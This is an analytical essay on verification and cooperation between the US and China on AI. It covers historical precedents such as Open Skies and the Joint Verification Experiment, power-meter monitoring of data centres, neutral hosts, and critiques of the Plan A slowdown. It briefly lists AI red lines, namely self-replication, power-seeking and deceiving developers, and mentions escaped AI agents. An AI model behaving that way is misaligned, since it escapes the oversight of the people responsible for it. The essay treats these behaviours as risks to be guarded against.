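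In 1955, President Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union let each other photograph their territory from the air. Moscow rejected the idea because it regarded the flights as spying, according to the Congressional Research Service (2016). The two sides eventually agreed on a version that strictly limited what the aircraft could record. The United States, Canada and 22 European countries signed the Treaty on Open Skies in March 1992, and its members had made 1,500 flights by October 2019, according to the Congressional Research Service (2019).

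The *Treaty On Open Skies* (Government of Canada, 2002) limits cameras to a resolution of 30 centimetres, heat sensors to 50 centimetres and radar to three metres, so an inspector can recognise a tank but not read its markings. The sensors must be commercially available to all members. On the way to and from the inspection route, they are blocked by covers that only someone outside the aircraft can remove. The treaty bans equipment for intercepting electronic signals and gives each pair of countries an equal number of flights over each other's territory.

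The host country could inspect the aircraft before take-off or insist on supplying its own, as Bucknall and colleagues note. It also received the same pictures as the visitors, so it knew what they had learned.

An AI agreement could limit power meters in the same way. The method that Kimpson, Baker and Graham tested needs two readings a second, whereas Gargiulo and Kulp's probe takes ten million. Fast measurements close to a chip can reveal much more than whether the chip is training a model. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) cites earlier research that recovered the structure of a neural network from the magnetic field around a chip's power cable. A slow meter on the site's main supply could not reveal that structure, and the host could keep a copy of every reading.

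Inspection would still give each side some intelligence about the other. Even a slow meter might show when a company finished training its next model. Both governments would also want to exempt military data centres from inspection, and a cheat could then move forbidden work there.

The Open Skies treaty limited the sensors that planes could carry, but its members still disputed access. The United States complained that Russia restricted flights near Moscow and refused them over parts of its south-west (Congressional Research Service, 2017). The United States left the treaty in 2020 and Russia followed in 2021. By then, the flights' pictures were less detailed than some commercial satellite images, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation points out. But the flights had given smaller members without their own satellites evidence that everyone accepted.

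### Could a shared tool hide a backdoor?

If American engineers supplied the device that monitored a Chinese data centre, Chinese officials would suspect that it copied more data than it should. Building the device together would not remove suspicion, because either team could hide a flaw in a chip, and no single test can prove that a complex chip has none.

Cankaya and colleagues avoid the problem with a design in which neither side has to trust the other's processors. The company and the inspectors each supply some of the parts and monitor what the other's parts do. An optical splitter, a passive piece of glass, sends a copy of the light in a cable down a second fibre. The company can use one splitter to confirm that only fingerprints reach the inspectors, and the inspectors can use another to confirm that the company has not altered the fingerprints.

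The device also needs random numbers, which a dishonest supplier could use to carry hidden messages. Each side therefore commits to a number before either reveals its own, and the device combines the two. The result is unpredictable as long as at least one side chose its number at random.

This is a good answer in theory, but the device would face attacks from two of the world's most capable intelligence services, and nobody has yet tested a complete version against either. Simpler tools have less room for backdoors. A power meter clamped around a cable has no connection to the company's computers, and the host could take an identical meter apart beforehand.

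### Measuring each other's bombs

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. They planned to check each other's tests from a distance with seismometers, but the same explosion produces stronger signals in some kinds of rock than in others. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) gives the example of an 80-kiloton American test in Alaska that looked like 300 kilotons when analysts used the formula for Nevada. Soviet tests in Kazakhstan looked larger than they were for similar reasons. The US government accused Moscow of likely violations, and the Senate did not approve the treaty.

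In 1987 the American and Soviet governments asked their weapons scientists to help, which led to the Joint Verification Experiment. In 1988 each country exploded a nuclear bomb at its own test site while the other's scientists measured the explosion. *Test ban compliance* describes the American method. Technicians lowered a cable into a separate hole about 15 metres from the bomb, and the speed at which the shock wave crushed the cable showed how powerful the explosion was. The visitors could therefore measure the explosion's power, the one quantity the treaty limited, without examining the bomb. Each side also tried seismic measurement and shared the data, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat*.

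The Senate approved the treaty in September 1990. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* credits the experiment with making the approval possible. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team in Nevada, thought the experiment's main result was the chance to get to know American nuclear scientists.

Van der Vink and Paine argue, however, that seismology had been good enough all along, since every Soviet test fell within the range of error expected if Moscow was obeying the limit. They say American opponents of a complete test ban exaggerated the doubts about verification to delay further restrictions. The two countries carried out about 500 underground tests between 1976, when the limit took effect, and the treaty's ratification.

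American and Chinese scientists could run a similar experiment with AI at little risk. Each country would train a small open-weight model in one of its own data centres while visitors recorded the power supply. The visitors would write down when they thought training had started and stopped, and the hosts would then disclose the true times. Both governments would learn how well the method works outside a simulation. Officials who oppose any limit on AI could still demand better evidence indefinitely, as opponents of a test ban did. The two governments could make that harder by agreeing beforehand how accurate the method has to be.

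## Could a neutral country or body host the work?

American and Soviet scientists measured each other's bombs in 1988 without a third party, but American and Chinese AI researchers may need one simply because they find it hard to meet. Xiao reports that their opportunities for direct contact are increasingly limited. Xiao considers meetings online or in third countries essential, so that researchers can talk without fearing that a technical meeting will make later travel harder or cause political trouble for their employers.

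### Four jobs for a host

A host could provide a meeting place for the two countries, run a secretariat (the permanent staff who prepare meetings and keep records), test AI models for them, or hold sensitive material such as test questions. An unreliable host could do far more harm in some of these jobs than in others.

| Job | Trust needed in the host | If hackers break in | If one side presses the host |
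|---|---|---|---|
| Lend a room | Very little | They overhear the talks | The talks move elsewhere |
| Run a secretariat | Some, for fair agendas and minutes | They get drafts, emails and participants' names | Staff favour that side, or lose their posts |
| Test models | A great deal, for honest results and discretion | They get scores and perhaps methods | That side sees results early or uses the testers to spy |
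| Hold material in custody | The most | They get whatever the host can read | The host hands material over or refuses to return it |

A host is worth having only if it removes more risk than it adds. Let h be the chance that the host leaks and K the cost of a leak. Joining an agreement then pays when:

p × B > (1 − p) × L + h × K

In the invented example of limits with good checks, B was 10, L was 3 and the trust threshold was about 23%. If the host held secrets worth 30 and had a 10% chance of leaking them, the threshold would double to 46%. If it held only meeting minutes worth 1, with the same chance of a leak, the threshold would be 24%.

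Meeting places are easy to replace. From 1955, American and Chinese ambassadors met in Geneva and later in Warsaw because their governments had no diplomatic relations. They held 136 meetings in 15 years, and in 1970 they switched to their own embassies, partly because they assumed their Polish hosts were listening. In 2025, the two countries' trade negotiators met in Geneva, London, Stockholm, Madrid and Kuala Lumpur, and changing cities made no obvious difference.

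A secretariat is more exposed. In 2002 the United States, which paid more than a fifth of the budget of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, persuaded other members to dismiss its director-general, José Bustani. A tribunal later ruled the dismissal unlawful, but Bustani did not return. Hackers are also a danger. In January 2022 the International Committee of the Red Cross found that intruders had reached confidential data on more than 515,000 people, stored on servers in Switzerland. A stolen list of participants in an AI dialogue would be much shorter, but it could do the kind of harm that worries Xiao.

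A testing body can be used for spying. In the 1990s, UN weapons inspectors in Iraq accepted technical help from American intelligence. Press reports in early 1999 revealed that the United States had used the inspections to eavesdrop on Iraq's military for its own purposes. The inspectors had already left Iraq by then, and their commission never returned. An institute that tested both countries' models would be at least as tempting to use this way, because it would learn how each side draws out a model's abilities.

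Custody works only if the host resists pressure in a crisis. In September 2023 the United States let $6 billion of Iranian oil money move to accounts in Qatar, from which Iran could buy humanitarian goods. A month later, after Hamas attacked Israel, American officials said they had an understanding with Qatar to keep the money where it was. Qatar could still release the money later, but a host that gave one government a copy of the other's test questions could not undo the disclosure.

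Encryption can reduce how much the two governments must trust a host that stores their files. The owner of a file encrypts it and splits the key into three parts, one for each government and one for the host. If any two parts can open the file, a government needs only the host's help to read its rival's secrets. If all three are required, neither a hacker nor a disloyal host can read the file alone, but the owner can withhold its part when a dispute makes the file important. For many purposes, the host could store only cryptographic fingerprints (hashes) of files that stay with their owners, which would be useless to a thief.

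### Singapore and Switzerland

Singapore has the best recent record on AI safety. In April 2025 its government held the conference that produced the *Singapore Consensus*, a list of research priorities covering how to assess risks, build trustworthy systems and control systems already in use. China Focus counts 88 signatories from 11 countries and takes the conference as proof that both sides will accept a third country as convener. That is a fair conclusion about researchers, but they could not commit their governments, and agreeing on research priorities is much easier than agreeing on which activities to stop. Singapore also has skilled testers, who led part of the joint exercise on AI agents.

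China has reason to doubt Singapore's neutrality. In December 2025 Singapore was one of the seven founders of Pax Silica, an American-led group that aims to secure supplies of AI models, chips and critical minerals. The group had 25 signatories by August 2026, according to The Next Web's *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose*. Washington also has doubts about Singapore, since its November chip rule treats the country as a place from which chips may leak to China.

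Beijing has nevertheless invited Singapore to join the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), the body it launched in Shanghai in July 2026. Singapore will consider the invitation, according to CNA's *Josephine Teo on Singapore's position on global AI cooperation initiatives* (2026). The Association of Southeast Asian Nations has no common position on WAICO or the US-led Pax Silica. Joining WAICO could put Singapore at odds with Washington. A Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post (2026) describes a draft State Department letter that would tell partners that Pax Silica is incompatible with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with American ones. The draft did not name China and had not been sent as of August. At that time, Kazakhstan was the only country known to belong to both groupings.

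Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, ended a four-day visit to China on 21 November with an agreement to deepen cooperation on AI, and said that Singapore wanted to stay open to both American and Chinese technology (Yew, 2026, *Amid US-China tech rivalry, Singapore wants to be open to both*). In CNA's *Some US-China bifurcation may be inevitable, but Singapore still has room* (2026), Wong says this depends on the two powers not colliding, but a host is most useful when they do. Hackers also target Singapore. In July 2025 its government disclosed an attack on critical infrastructure by a group that American security researchers link to China, a link Beijing rejects. Singapore could offer rooms, staff and tests that use harmless questions, but neither the US nor China would be wise to store its secrets there.

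Switzerland has done less on AI safety but has far more experience as a venue. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev first met in Geneva in 1985, and the American and Chinese governments held AI talks there in 2024 and trade talks in 2025. Swiss diplomats have also carried messages between Washington and Tehran since 1980. Switzerland was not a founder of Pax Silica, and it is not on the list of 37 WAICO members in SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026).

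Switzerland has not always been neutral in practice, however. From 1970 the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold governments cipher machines with hidden weaknesses. A Swiss parliamentary inquiry found in 2020 that Swiss intelligence had known since 1993. The Soviet Union and China were never customers because they already suspected the company's Western ties, and China would suspect a Swiss vault for the same reason. Russia stopped regarding Switzerland as neutral in 2022, when the Swiss adopted EU sanctions over the invasion of Ukraine.

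Switzerland has technical skill as well as experience hosting diplomats. In 2025 Swiss universities released Apertus, an open-weight model with up to 70 billion parameters, trained on a national supercomputer with more than 10,000 Nvidia chips. That is more than enough computing power to test other developers' open-weight models. But the chips are American, and in January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have capped exports of AI chips to both Switzerland and Singapore. The Trump administration dropped the rule before it took effect, but a Swiss or Singaporean laboratory publishing a result that the US government disliked would still know that it depended on the United States for its next chips.

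### The United Nations and the Shanghai organisation

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue on AI governance. The dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026, and The Next Web calls it a neutral venue "in theory". The panel's 40 members, including two Americans and two Chinese, serve as individuals. They summarise evidence on civilian AI and may not prescribe policy. In February 2026 the United States was one of two countries that voted against appointing them.

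A summary signed by scientists from both countries would give officials a common reference and require almost no trust. But the panel has no laboratory and no authority to test models or keep secrets. Also, not every American official regards the UN as neutral. Secretary-General António Guterres attended WAICO's launch and called it a "natural development" of an initiative Xi had proposed in 2023, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Guterres may only have been polite to his hosts, but the remark will not have improved his standing in Washington.

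WAICO grew from 29 signatories in July to 38, including Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa. In November China became the first to approve the founding agreement, and the organisation was still preparing for full operation, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). An opinion piece, Washington Examiner's *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026), criticises the organisation for calling itself "World" while leaving out the United States. According to SESEC, any state may join, and the governing Council may also admit non-members as observers, so American officials could attend without signing the agreement.

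They are unlikely to. One told Reuters that WAICO was "designed by China to advance a competing vision for AI". Two of the experts in CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026) disagree about how far China designed it for that purpose. Michael Caster of the rights group ARTICLE 19 sees a parallel institution led by Beijing that will make China's approach seem normal by training officials and setting standards. Veronika Blablová, a CEIAS researcher, thinks WAICO mainly brings together help that China already gives poorer countries.

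Even if Caster is wrong, Washington would not accept WAICO as a host for US–China work, because China proposed it and houses it. Beijing would not accept a secretariat in Washington either. WAICO's priorities are also training, technology partnerships and support for the UN, not tests for catastrophic risk. Still, many people in its member countries will run Chinese open-weight models, and Blablová thinks WAICO could make AI safer if it encouraged stricter testing. Kenya belongs to WAICO and also took part in the joint testing exercise with Singapore and Britain, so it could share testing methods between the two groups without Washington and Beijing having to meet.

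### The unofficial dialogues

Researchers have already begun talks without waiting for a neutral host. According to Kimmel, Concordia AI counts twelve Track II dialogues on AI between China and the West, some of which may involve Europeans more than Americans. The most prominent on technical questions are the International Dialogues on AI Safety, convened by the Safe AI Forum, an American organisation. They met five times from October 2023, first at Ditchley Park in England and then in Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London. Participants have included Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Andrew Yao of China, both winners of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science.

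At the Beijing session in March 2024 the participants named five "red lines" that no AI system should cross:

- copying or improving itself without human approval
- seeking power
- helping people to make weapons of mass destruction
- carrying out serious cyberattacks on its own
- deceiving its developers or regulators

The Shanghai session in July 2025 focused on deception. In March 2026, researchers from the Safe AI Forum met Chinese scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai, where they compared the two countries' rules for the most advanced models and discussed international coordination.

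It is hard to trace any policy to one of these texts. China's safety framework of September 2025 warned about AI that replicates itself, eighteen months after the Beijing statement did. The timing is consistent with the statement having influenced the framework, and several Chinese participants advise their government, but officials could have taken the idea from many research papers. There is even less evidence of influence on American policy. The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue published a glossary with parallel American and Chinese definitions of AI terms in August 2024 and updated it in January 2026. The glossary directly addresses misunderstandings like the one over *anquan*, but China Focus finds no mechanism for passing its definitions to NIST, the American standards agency.

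Distance from government both protects and weakens these meetings. Two private foundations, Berggruen and Minderoo, pay for the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, so neither government can end it by cutting a budget. But Washington's AI policy comes largely from other think tanks, which focus on competition with China and have little contact with the people in the dialogues. Chinese research institutes are closer to their government, which gives them more influence at home but means their foreign partners cannot always tell an independent opinion from an official one.

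Some repairs would take little effort. China Focus suggests that each country's standards body appoint someone to follow the dialogues. Kimmel wants officials to tell the experts which gaps in their knowledge need filling, and to spend more time at the margins of the meetings. Both ideas would make the talks slightly less independent, but that seems a fair trade for gaining readers in government.

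### Pugwash

In 1955 Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein called on scientists to meet and discuss the danger of nuclear weapons. Two years later the industrialist Cyrus Eaton paid for 22 of them to meet in Pugwash, Nova Scotia. Seven came from the United States, three from the Soviet Union and one, the physicist Zhou Peiyuan, from China. They attended as individuals and kept their discussions private, and the conferences have continued since.

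The test-ban negotiations are the clearest case of a Pugwash idea reaching a head of government. The United States wanted inspectors on Soviet soil to check whether suspicious tremors were earthquakes or nuclear tests, and the Soviet Union called this spying. In September 1962, three American and three Soviet scientists at a Pugwash meeting proposed sealed, automatic seismic stations that could record tremors without foreign staff. In December, Khrushchev offered Kennedy three such stations. But the two governments could not agree on how many inspections should accompany them, so their 1963 treaty did not ban underground tests.

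Pugwash also gave American scientists years to persuade Soviet colleagues that missile defences would speed up the arms race. Some historians credit those conversations with part of the change in Soviet thinking before the 1972 treaty, but Moscow also had military and financial reasons to accept limits.

Both US and Soviet politics interfered with the Pugwash conferences. In 1961 staff of a US Senate subcommittee accused them of serving Soviet propaganda, while the Soviet authorities decided which of their scientists could travel. The most telling loss was China, whose scientists stopped attending after 1960, as Beijing fell out with Moscow, and returned only in 1985. Pugwash survived the Cuban missile crisis and the Vietnam War, but for 25 years it offered no way to talk to China while China built its nuclear arsenal.

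### The institute at Laxenburg

In 1966 President Lyndon Johnson asked McGeorge Bundy, his former national security adviser, to explore creating a research centre that East and West could share. In October 1972, after six years of negotiation, scientific institutions from twelve countries founded the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), which studies problems that cross borders, such as energy and pollution. Austria restored a palace at Laxenburg, near Vienna, and leased it to the institute for a token rent.

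The institute's founders balanced American and Soviet roles rather than looking for neutral people. The American decision theorist Howard Raiffa was its first director, and the Soviet official Jermen Gvishiani chaired its council. The American and Soviet academies of science paid equal shares. The members were academies and similar bodies rather than governments, so East Germans could join before Washington recognised their state. The researchers avoided work on weapons.

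IIASA's best-known achievement was a computer model of acid rain. The model estimated where the wind would carry each country's sulphur emissions and compared the amount landing in each place with what the soil and lakes there could absorb. Negotiators could then see which cuts would do the most good for a given cost. European governments used the model to set their national targets in a 1994 protocol on sulphur, so they were negotiating over figures that researchers from both East and West had helped calculate. The protocol came 22 years after IIASA was founded, and by then the Cold War had ended.

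A Soviet official left the institute in 1981 after Norway connected him with espionage. The Reagan administration then stopped paying for American membership, and the National Academy of Sciences withdrew at the end of 1982. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences took its place with private money, so American researchers stayed. China joined in 2002.

An AI institute of this kind could develop power meters, definitions of an incident and methods for re-running training, all of which both countries could publish. Dangerous-capability evaluations would be a bad fit, because one spying case damaged even an institute that studied sulphur, and one that held tests of whether AI can help make biological weapons would attract many more spies.

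### Is anyone neutral enough?

Sceptics say that no state with the necessary skill is neutral, and for testing they are largely right. Britain has perhaps the best government testers outside the US and China, but it is an American ally and helped CAISI test Kimi K3. Singapore and Switzerland have skill and some independence, but both need American chips.

Balancing the two sides within a body, as IIASA did, does not always solve the problem. American and Chinese troops fought each other in the Korean War, and the armistice created a commission to check that neither side brought in reinforcements. The American-led command chose Sweden and Switzerland as members, and the Chinese and North Koreans chose Poland and Czechoslovakia. The four rarely agreed on what they saw. In 1956 the American-led command expelled the inspection teams from South Korea, accusing the communist members of obstruction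 and spying. IIASA's staff had an easier task, because pointing out an error in a model of acid rain did not mean accusing anyone of breaking a promise.

Both powers also prefer to deal with each other directly. Their presidents met in Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen in 2026, and the incident channel they agreed on has no third party. That is the right choice for urgent warnings, because sending a message about an escaped AI agent through Geneva would delay it and give one more organisation the chance to leak it. But either government can cancel direct talks. When China suspended its official talks in 2022, the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue continued. Smaller countries have their own reasons for wanting a role. According to Yew, Wong warned in November that the world was too complex for the United States, China and Russia to run between them.

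Trump's opposition to global rules would rule out an international regulator as host, and probably any body with power to set standards, but it is a minor obstacle to others. He repeated that opposition in Shenzhen in November, but it was already settled policy in February, when a statement in the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) referred to "the rejection of global governance."

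It does not rule out meetings. According to the Chinese account that EconoTimes cites, Trump also called in Shenzhen for cooperation on "super intelligence". Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'* (2026) reports that his officials see "potential benefits" in working with other countries on some issues, although the official it cites was describing talks with allies. The Washington Examiner reports that in September American and Chinese ministers joined a consensus statement on emerging technologies at the Group of 20, a forum of major economies. The statement promoted innovation, which made it easy for Washington to accept. A Swiss or Singaporean host that provided a room for American and Chinese testers and managed their schedule would be asking for less than agreement on a consensus statement.

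## Which proposals do critics call naive, and are they right?

Critics mostly call proposals naive when they would have the US and China slow AI development together. Few people would say the same of letting American and Chinese testers meet in Geneva, though some critics object to any cooperation with Beijing on AI. Some advocates of a slowdown reply that the modest steps are the naive ones, because they do nothing to slow the race.

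### Plan A

The AI Futures Project, led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, released the most detailed plan for a joint slowdown, Plan A, in July 2026. The group's *AI 2040* calls the plan "primarily a recommendation, not a prediction". Kimmel calls it "wide-eyed".

In the scenario, the United States and China strike a deal in 2029, about a year before AI would otherwise have taken over AI research completely. The early steps below follow hardlyworking1, in *Executive summary*, and most of the later ones follow Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who wrote small parts of the scenario:

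1. Each country declares its compute.
2. Everyone stops training new models, though companies can probably go on running the ones they have.
3. After long negotiations, training resumes in licensed data centres that the other side inspects. Both countries raise a ceiling on capabilities at the same rate.
4. Companies publish their research, so that outsiders can see what they are building and laggards can catch up.
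5. In the mid-2030s development pauses again, at AI about as able as the best human experts. Those systems work on making smarter ones safe, and superintelligence arrives in 2040.

| Step | What it assumes of the United States | What it assumes of China |
|---|---|---|
| Declaring compute | It can make private companies disclose their data centres | It will admit foreign inspectors and account for smuggled chips |
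| Pausing training | A president will stop while ahead | Its leaders will see superintelligence as near and dangerous |
| Publishing research | It will hand American methods to Chinese companies | It will open its own laboratories to view |
| Pausing again | Several administrations in a row will keep the deal | It will stay under the ceiling after catching up |

The scenario offers a justification only for the right-hand column. Astral Codex Ten explains that the scenario assumes America makes wise choices, while other countries' behavior has to be believable.

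American politicians have shown little sign of making those choices. Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026) reported in August that likely Democratic presidential candidates were avoiding Senator Bernie Sanders's call to pause AI. Midterm candidates were quicker to support a pause on building data centres, but they were responding to voters who dislike the projects. Trump said in November that he did not mind guardrails but would not accept rules that put the country in "a deep second position", according to The Yeshiva World's *"NO ILLUSIONS": Bessent Unveils New U.S.-China Channel On "Superintelligence"*.

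The assumptions about China are a little more plausible than they were. In November *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that AI could threaten human survival if it began to improve itself very rapidly. jacquesthibs (2026) reports in *Trump on superintelligence* that Matt Sheehan considers this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. But the *Qiushi* article did not call for slowing down. Friedman points out in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Chinese leaders could take the danger seriously and still prefer weaker AI that they control to stronger AI that foreigners inspect.

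### Who would gain from a slowdown?

Friedman mainly objects that a shared fear does not settle who gives up what. Plan A makes the deal attractive to China by offering it American algorithms, time to catch up and a place near the frontier, the concessions Washington is least likely to make. But Beijing would see a deal that preserved the American lead as containment. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, agrees that China will not accept a pact that keeps it permanently in second place. He concludes that Washington needs leverage, and would threaten "throttling" to push Beijing towards a mutual deal.

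This objection would hold even if China kept every promise. Losing the lead reduces B, the benefit to the United States when both sides comply. If an American official values the lead more than the added safety, B is negative, and neither trust nor inspection would make the deal worthwhile.

Someone who expects a race to end in disaster will accept more drawbacks in a pause. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, concedes that it would give up the American technological lead, risk leaking sensitive information through inspections and impose costs on industry and financial markets, but still favours an agreement over racing. According to Semafor, the accelerationists who criticised Plan A reject the premise that superintelligence is bound to destroy humanity. Much of the disagreement over a pause is therefore about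 how dangerous AI is, which better information about China would not resolve.

Cheating is a further danger. Plan A estimates that the two governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips. Epoch AI counts 20.2 million frontier chips, so the untraced 1.5% would be about 300,000. If one country hid them all, and each was as fast as an H100, they could exceed the loosest cap in the draft treaties, 10^27 operations, in just over three months. Public estimates of the untraceable share are higher, though governments could demand sales records that researchers cannot see.

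The authors reply that a secret project would have far less compute than the declared ones. They think it would need more than a decade to produce runaway progress and put its chance of winning below 10%. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's blog objected that China would gain from such a deal whether or not its secret project won, because the deal would slow America down. The objection is right, so the temptation to cheat (T) can be substantial even when the secret project is unlikely to win. But the deal would also constrain China, since its declared companies would have to stay under the ceiling too.

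Plan A could also fail without any secret project. By Friedman's account, the authors see a roughly 48% chance that the deal would collapse or be seriously impaired within ten years. Astral Codex Ten mentions two discouraging precedents. Russia suspended New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, in 2023, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. If a failed deal did as much harm as being cheated, a 52% chance of success would justify joining only if that harm were no more than about 1.1 times the gain from success. This is a rough test, because even a deal that failed in its eighth year would have gained some time.

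Failure would also become more dangerous the longer the deal lasted, because companies would keep adding chips while the deal held back research. If it broke down, they could use all of those chips in the race. In an interview with Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo said that the race could resume with ten or even a hundred times as much compute. The researcher Tom Davidson calls this problem "dry tinder", and *Plan A*, a list of suggestions for further work, repeats the criticism.

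Plan A proposes destroying the new data centres if the deal fails. To make that threat credible, it would put some Chinese data centres in Canada and some American ones in Mongolia, within the rival's reach. Friedman replies that valuable, exposed machines invite a first strike, or a hasty one during a false alarm. Jervis's work on the security dilemma supports Friedman, since each side would have cause to act before the other did.

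It would be unfair to call Plan A naive about its chances. Friedman says individual authors gave the plan a 3–15% chance of happening, and the figure in the interview was 5–20% for Plan A or something like it. Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if governments adopt it. But it would be naive for a government to neglect other precautions because it expected such a deal.

Supporters of a slowdown also disagree about who should go first. Amodei thinks the United States should pause only if China does. He rates the chances as "very low" but says "we should try", according to International Business Times' *Top AI Companies Keep Urging Caution With Its Development* (2026). Kokotajlo now thinks Washington should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it, because Chinese progress depends largely on American progress. Z.AI ran into trouble after American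 companies got better at blocking distillation, which gives Kokotajlo some support. But Z.AI announced an efficient new design the same week, which suggests that a leader who slowed down alone would lose ground.

Declaring compute without also agreeing to a pause is much easier to defend. If a country honestly declared its large civilian data centres while its rival lied, it would reveal little that satellites had not already shown. Despite these criticisms, Friedman thinks limited access to declared civilian sites could be worthwhile.

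### The case against any cooperation

In *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) describes an argument he often hears: America must slow down before it loses control of AI, but it cannot unless China does too, and China will not. He notes that many people who give their views on the subject first say they are not China experts. Even if they are right about China, the argument rules out only a mutual slowdown and gives no reason to refuse a warning about an escaped AI agent.

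Some people in and around Congress want to speed up AI development. The USCC, a commission that advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence in *U.S. China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024). In January 2025 Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced a bill to stop American companies from doing AI research with Chinese ones. Fear of AI does not by itself make a politician want to work with China, since Hawley also worries about the technology and later that year co-sponsored a bill to make the government test advanced AI.

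The hawks whom Kimmel describes add that Beijing gives little in talks and gains time. The first complaint has some merit. *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026) cites a Concordia AI report that found only five of ten leading Chinese developers published safety test results with any release over the past year. But China can gain time from talks only if Washington holds something back for their sake, and so far it has not. The Commerce Department issued its chip rule three days before the November meeting between Trump and Xi, and Treasury Secretary Bessent made no commitment to slow AI down.

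Delay would do much more harm under Plan A, where training stops before the long negotiations begin. A government with hidden chips could use them while its diplomats argued over procedure. A government that preferred a halt in the race to a final settlement could also prolong the talks.

The complaint that the two sides define terms differently also applies to only some proposals. It is a serious objection to a promise to keep AI "controllable", and a more serious one to a ceiling on capabilities, because the two governments would have to agree on what counts as a capability and how to measure it. It hardly matters for a message giving the time of an AI system's escape and the addresses of the machines involved.

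Thorbecke reports that Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's rise. Xi objected in July to "overstretching the national security concept". Such suspicion is most justified for a pause agreed while America leads, since it could keep China in second place if the later steps never came. There is little reason to suspect a channel that limits nobody's technology.

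### The 2015 agreement on cyber theft

The critics' best evidence that Beijing breaks its word is the agreement on commercial hacking that Barack Obama and Xi announced in Washington on 25 September 2015. American prosecutors had charged five Chinese military officers in May 2014 with hacking companies, and by the summer of 2015 the Obama administration was preparing sanctions. Shortly before his own visit, Xi sent his security chief, Meng Jianzhu, to Washington for four days of talks.

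Each government promised not to "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" to give its companies an advantage. They also agreed to answer each other's requests for help with investigations, hold ministerial meetings twice a year and set up a hotline for disputes. The promise did not cover ordinary spying. Hackers whom American officials linked to China had recently taken records on more than 21 million people from the US government's personnel office, and the agreement would have allowed such a theft.

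The evidence on what happened next is mixed:

- CrowdStrike, an American security company, reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese government tried to break into seven American technology and drug companies in the first three weeks. The first attempt came the day after the announcement.
- FireEye, another security company, found that break-ins by groups based in China had fallen by about 90% in the two years to mid-2016. But the decline had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the promise, and 13 groups were still breaking into company networks after it.
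- In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, said that China was well outside the agreement, although attacks had dropped dramatically since 2015.
- The next month, American prosecutors charged two men with working with China's Ministry of State Security to hack more than 45 technology companies and government agencies. China denied the accusation.

Analysts disagree about the cause of the decline. Some credit the threat of sanctions, which would explain why Xi agreed. Others point to Xi's anti-corruption campaign, which made it riskier for officers to hack for private profit, and to a military reorganisation that began at the end of 2015. Much of the work also passed to the Ministry of State Security, whose hackers were better at hiding, so part of the apparent decline may be thefts that companies failed to notice.

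The agreement had no end date, and neither side formally cancelled it. The Trump administration and China reaffirmed it in October 2017. In March 2018 the administration cited continuing cyber theft as one of its reasons for new tariffs, and the regular meetings stopped during the trade war that followed. China probably had less reason for restraint once it faced the kind of penalty it had hoped to avoid.

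The case is a weaker argument against all cooperation than it looks. The United States said that it did not steal secrets for its companies, so keeping its own promise required almost no change in its behavior. It gave up immediate sanctions, which it could impose later, and may have got a year or two of reduced theft in return. Because the United States had little to lose if China broke its promise, even a fairly doubtful promise was worth accepting.

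Critics have a much stronger case against a training pause that rests on promises. The 2015 US–China agreement on cyber theft had no inspectors, and whether a theft violated it depended on the thief's intent. If a pause failed in the same way, the honest side would discover that its rival had spent those years building a better AI, and sanctions could not make up the lost time.

### What supporters of talks reply

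Jeannette Chu, who handled export controls at the American embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, defends talks as "self-preservation". In remarks reported by Chow, she said talks show where China is going with AI and where it has succeeded or failed. She argued that a country that refuses to talk loses the chance to understand China's vulnerabilities, let alone exploit them.

This is a good answer to a hawk who thinks that only China benefits. But Chinese officials can read it too, so it is a better reason to hold talks than to expect much candour in them. Thorbecke's version would be easier to defend in both capitals. She wants each side to see what the other fears and how it is responding, so that neither can use suspicion as an excuse for recklessness.

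Bessent answers that competition and limited cooperation can coexist. Announcing the dialogue's aims on 10 November, he said that the two countries should "harbor no illusions" about their differences. Xie Feng, China's ambassador, told the same audience that cooperation "may not resolve every challenge" but that "none can be resolved without it". Neither man had to concede anything to say this, but the Cold War agreements on naval incidents and nuclear testing show that rivals can cooperate while competing.

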